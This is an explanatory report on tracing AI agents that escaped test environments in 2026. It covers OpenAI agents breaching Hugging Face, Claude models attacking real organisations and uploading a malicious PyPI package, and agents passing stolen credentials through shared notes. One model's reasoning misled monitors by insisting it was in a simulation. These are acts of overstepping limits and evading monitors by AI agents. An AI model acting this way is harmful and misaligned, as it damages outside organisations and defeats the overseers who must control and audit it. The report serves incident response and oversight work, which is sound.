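It isn't clear what the agents obtained in Australia. iTnews' *Australian Medicare data portal "infiltrated" by OpenAI agent* reported that they accessed "public and non-public files". Majid and colleagues at Asymmetric found that some requests to pre-production systems returned data, all of it public as far as they knew. Both accounts could be true, because the government can examine its own servers, while Asymmetric's team could see only what other services had published. A government task force was still investigating in late September.

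The archive has a similar limitation. It shows requests for configuration files on the climate site, but Majid and colleagues found no evidence that these succeeded. It also shows requests that might have made the education database return more rows than it should, but the team didn't verify that these worked. Some other records had been erased or were inaccessible, so the team couldn't rule out access to sensitive data.

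The missing records also led to headlines about a cover-up. The Straits Times' *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says* (2026) notes in its body text that Asymmetric couldn't determine whether the loss was deliberate. Traces can also disappear for innocent reasons. Temporary mailboxes, which the agents tried to use, are normally designed to expire, and an administrator deleted the wiki page.

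OpenAI could settle much of this from its own logs. The scan reports preserve distinctive text that the agents wrote, and searching the June transcripts for that text would either find the run that produced it or give some reason to doubt the attribution. The institute's server logs could then show what that run received.

### How two companies found that they had the same incident

In the best-documented case, AI agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents ran on two models whose hacking skills OpenAI was testing, and they reached the internet from a test environment that was supposed to be closed. The dates below come from both companies' accounts.

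| Date (2026) | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | | Responders trace an alert to a cybersecurity test and let the test continue |
| 5 July | | Responders find an unauthorised account in the internal package store and take the store offline |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into production systems | |
| 16 July | Discloses the intrusion without knowing who is behind it | |
| 17 July | | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
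| 19 July | | Receives an alert about unusual activity on its own network |
| 20 July | Confirms that clues match | Finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files |
| 21 July | | Names its own models as the source |

Hugging Face was the first to notice that it had been attacked. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's monitoring system uses language models to sort security alerts, and a combination of alerts revealed the intrusion. The company then used AI agents to go through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than the usual days. Commercial models refused to help because the logs were full of real attack commands, so the company ran GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own machines.

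The behaviour in those logs showed that the attacker was an autonomous agent system. Hugging Face also thought the scaffold looked like one built for security research, which was a reasonable guess because the agents were in a hacking test. But it couldn't tell which model the agents used. It suggested either a hosted model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an unrestricted open model, and neither was right. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, and the rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was running with reduced safeguards.

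No outsider could have had reference samples of the unreleased model, so a fingerprinting method could at best have returned "unknown". Given the error rates of such methods, it might well have named the wrong model.

Account and network records linked the agents to the intrusion at Hugging Face. While following up the alert of 19 July, OpenAI found that the agents had stored files in an account at an outside company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. Some of the files contained Hugging Face credentials. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, it replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials after an intrusion into its own systems. Hugging Face had also found the same Organization 1 account and the network name of OpenAI's package store.

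OpenAI writes that the matching credentials made a common cause possible and that the other two clues supported it further. Bayes' rule shows why several clues together are so much stronger than one:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{clue} \mid \text{OpenAI's agents did it})}{P(\text{clue} \mid \text{someone else did it})}$$

Suppose an investigator first gives OpenAI's agents a 1% chance of being responsible, or odds of 1 to 99 (all numbers here are invented). Other attackers can steal the same credentials, so a credential match might be only 20 times as likely if OpenAI's agents did it as if someone else did. The match raises the chance to about 17%. The name of an internal OpenAI server would rarely appear in anyone else's attack. If finding it is 500 times as likely when OpenAI's agents are responsible, it raises the chance further, to about 99%. Multiplying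 the odds by 20 and then by 500 assumes that the clues are independent, but an attacker who wanted to frame OpenAI could have planted both.

Credentials could also have led investigators to the wrong people. The agents had found credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online, and the Organization 1 account belonged to one of that company's customers, so an investigator who stopped at the account holder would have accused a victim. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to the police. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw the complaint. After OpenAI's announcement, Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

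OpenAI had held relevant evidence for weeks. In May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for each other, and responders later traced the June alert to the right test within OpenAI. But the people in charge of incident response didn't yet understand what the messages meant. On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face about the intrusion, but it asked as a possible victim, and the two companies didn't compare clues for another three days.

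### Searching the developer's own logs

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which a Claude model had got into real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes these cases. Anthropic found a fourth in August. In all four, the model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it some.

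Attributing these actions took no detective work, because every transcript came from a known test of a known model. The difficulty was finding the right transcripts. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes the search:

1. An AI agent searched about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which the model might have had internet access. This turned up the first three incidents.
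2. The search had missed a set of transcripts that also had internet access. Staff noticed them while collecting material for METR, an outside evaluation group, and found the fourth incident there. It dated from January.
3. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses.
4. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that this scan flagged, about 2% of the total. It found the same four incidents again and no others as serious.

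The fourth incident went unnoticed for about seven months, although Anthropic had a record of it the whole time. The wider search started from network addresses, which was sensible because a model's own words can mislead a monitor. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation. New monitors that read a model's reasoning missed this case when Anthropic tested them, because they concluded from the reasoning that no real harm was taking place.

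An outsider would have had much less evidence. Mythos 5 had registered on PyPI with a disposable email address and uploaded a malicious package, which 15 systems installed. The owners of those systems could have traced the package only as far as that throwaway account. In another incident, four separate runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company, which might have mistaken them for one persistent intruder.

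Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a further case, which the UK's AI Security Institute reported from its own testing of Mythos 5. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access and knew which model it was testing.

| Case | Who noticed first | What linked the actions to a developer's agents |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Credentials, an account and a server name that both companies had on record |
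| Anthropic's four incidents | Anthropic | Its own transcripts |
| UK AI Security Institute's test | The institute reported it | It had chosen the model itself |
| Australian health website | Unclear from public statements | The government named OpenAI; the public traces match in task and method |

In these cases, behaviour helped investigators to recognise that an agent was at work and to group traces that belonged together, but it never identified the developer on its own.

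### Had any of these agents changed itself?

Neither OpenAI's account of the intrusion nor Anthropic's summary of its four incidents describes an agent that rewrote its own prompt, scaffold or weights. The records that Asymmetric's team used couldn't have shown such a change, because an edit to a prompt inside a developer's test environment leaves no trace on a public website. So these incidents don't show whether investigators can keep tracking an agent after it rewrites itself.

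OpenAI's agents came close to this, though, by leaving notes, tools and stolen credentials in the package store, which later agents picked up and used. The notes worked much like a shared long-term memory. One agent found 14 exposed credentials and posted them for others. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found signing keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access. These later agents continued the earlier ones' work without being copies or descendants of them, so lineage is a poor guide to who did what.

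Training may also have put the habit of leaving notes into a model's weights. OpenAI says the research model was in training while agents were using the store this way, and that agents running on it later invented a new way to pass notes. If they learned the habit in training, no edit to the prompt or scaffold would remove it. OpenAI doesn't say that it tested this.

The investigators' methods would be hard to use on an agent that rewrites itself. Anthropic studied Mythos 5's motives by restarting the model from chosen points in its transcript, changing some of the evidence it saw, and checking whether its next actions changed. In July, Anthropic had mostly accepted Claude's statements about a simulation, and these tests were part of why it changed its mind. But the tests only work if the investigator still has the model and context exactly as they were. If an agent had since edited its prompt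 or weights without keeping the old version, a restart would test a different agent.

OpenAI's decision to move the research model's saved versions into restricted storage is useful for the same reason. An operator of a self-modifying agent would also have to save its prompt, memory, tools and scaffold, and do so before the incident.

### Which evidence survives a rewrite

When an agent rewrites its own code or prompts, the records that others already hold don't change. If a software company's agent deletes a customer's database on Monday and rewrites itself on Tuesday, the customer's log still shows Monday's login, but the agent that investigators find on Wednesday may no longer match Monday's traces.

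No experiment has compared how useful different kinds of evidence remain after such a change. The order below, from most to least durable, is a judgement based on these incidents and on the studies of fingerprints and habits.

| Evidence | After a rewrite | What it can identify | What can spoil it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and payment records | Unaffected, because a provider or developer keeps them | The account holder, and often the exact run | Stolen accounts; a move to someone else's hardware |
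| Accounts and credentials | Usually still in use | Traces with a common source | Sharing, theft and disposable accounts |
| Network addresses | Same while the agent stays on the same machine | A machine or organisation | Go-betweens, a move to another machine, deleted provider records |
| Task content | Same while the agent has the same assignment | Traces from one assignment | A new task, or other agents with the same one |
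| Timing | Dates remain useful; the rhythm of actions may change | Traces that may belong together | Coincidence; deliberate delays |
| Code | Parts may survive | Copies, descendants or borrowers | Rewriting, and code that agents share |
| Style and working habits | Often changes | A likely model or scaffold | New tools, prompts and settings |
| Prompts | Easily replaced | One version of an agent | A single edit |

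Computing records are the first to check because they are kept where the agent can't reach them. OpenAI could say which of its two models carried out most of the steps at Hugging Face, and Anthropic could match each incident to a version of Claude. Outsiders normally can't see these records. Payment records played no visible part in any of the cases. Mythos 5 did look for a way to pay for a phone number and tried to use credentials for payment services, so a payment trail could have led to someone else.

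Accounts rank high on durability, but they identify individual agents poorly when many agents share them. OpenAI had given its test agents shared credentials for the package store, so a login there showed that some agent had connected but not which one. A separate credential for each run is much more useful to an investigator. The company stopped giving shared credentials to new runs in early July.

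A network address can identify an organisation, as the server name did for Hugging Face, but it stops being useful once an agent sends its requests through a public service. An agent can't drop its task as easily, because the task usually comes from the operator. Task content was the best clue Asymmetric's team had for grouping traces, but it gives little indication of who assigned the task.

Timing provides two kinds of evidence: the dates of actions and the pauses between them. Dates in other people's logs can't change, and they can rule out a suspect, for example if the agent wasn't running on the date logged. Pauses are part of an agent's habits, and the browser-agent classifiers that relied partly on them did no better than chance in an unfamiliar scaffold.

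Investigators also need to be careful about inferring from shared code that one agent descended from another. At Hugging Face, separate agents reproduced the same attack techniques, partly from material that others had posted. Identical code would therefore have been poor evidence of descent, though good evidence that the agents were in contact.

Suppose the company's forgotten copy, running on the second machine, deletes someone's database. The database's owner would do best to start with the login the copy used and the address it connected from, and then ask whoever runs that machine who rented it. The model provider could say which account paid for the calls. Comparing files is most useful at the end, when the investigator has the machine and wants to know whether its contents came from the company's agent. If the copy used a stolen account for both the machine and the model, the files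 might be the only evidence left.

### The US guidance of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. The document uses "super intelligence", or SI, where most people would write AI.

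The guidance defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's rules or controls. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action, so if an agent steals data because of a malicious instruction on a website, the agencies don't treat the theft as the primary cause of a control incident. An investigator has to know where the agent's instructions came from before classifying what happened.

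The definition also distinguishes an incident's source from its target. The agent is the source of a control incident, and an information system is the target of a cybersecurity incident, so one event can be both. On 16 July, Hugging Face could see only that it was a target. Only a comparison with OpenAI's records showed that the same event was also a control incident.

Several of the practices would make agents easier to trace:

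| Practice | How it helps with tracing |
|---|---|
| Use single-use infrastructure where possible, and limit communication between agents to intended channels | Each machine then belongs to one run, and fewer agents inherit each other's material |
| Map and restrict the ways an agent could persist or communicate without permission, especially by copying model weights or running a model unmonitored | An operator is more likely to know about a copy |
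| Send any necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway | The operator has its own record of outside contacts |
| Set clear indicators and severity scores for incidents and near-misses | Staff are less likely to dismiss an early alert |
| Create a channel for reports from affected outsiders | A victim can compare clues with the developer sooner |

For detection and response, the guidance calls on organisations to monitor unexpected activity, check the monitors themselves, and collect, retain and analyse evidence. Its last three practices cover coordination with affected parties, notification of the government and public disclosure. These three would address the Australian complaint about delay, but they are voluntary.

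Single-use machines can also make incidents harder to investigate, because if an operator deletes a machine after each run, any evidence stored only on that machine is lost. To preserve the logs, the operator would have to send them elsewhere while the agent is still running and keep them where the agent can't edit them.

*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the agencies caution against relying only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Earlier in October, METR's president had told Congress that leading companies relied almost entirely on AI for this monitoring because of the volume of data. In Anthropic's case, Mythos 5's reasoning misled the monitors that read it, which shows the risk. But people can't read 481 million transcripts either. A simple automatic check can flag outside network addresses for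 closer review without depending on the agent to describe its actions honestly.

None of the ten technical controls under the first practice includes an agent ID or a record of the changes an agent makes to itself. A company could follow all ten and know which machine contacted which website, but not which version of the prompt was in use at the time. For a self-modifying agent, it would also need to keep a dated copy of each version as evidence. More detailed advice may follow, since NIST's bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2 November 2026) lists monitoring and evidence collection among the areas for future work.
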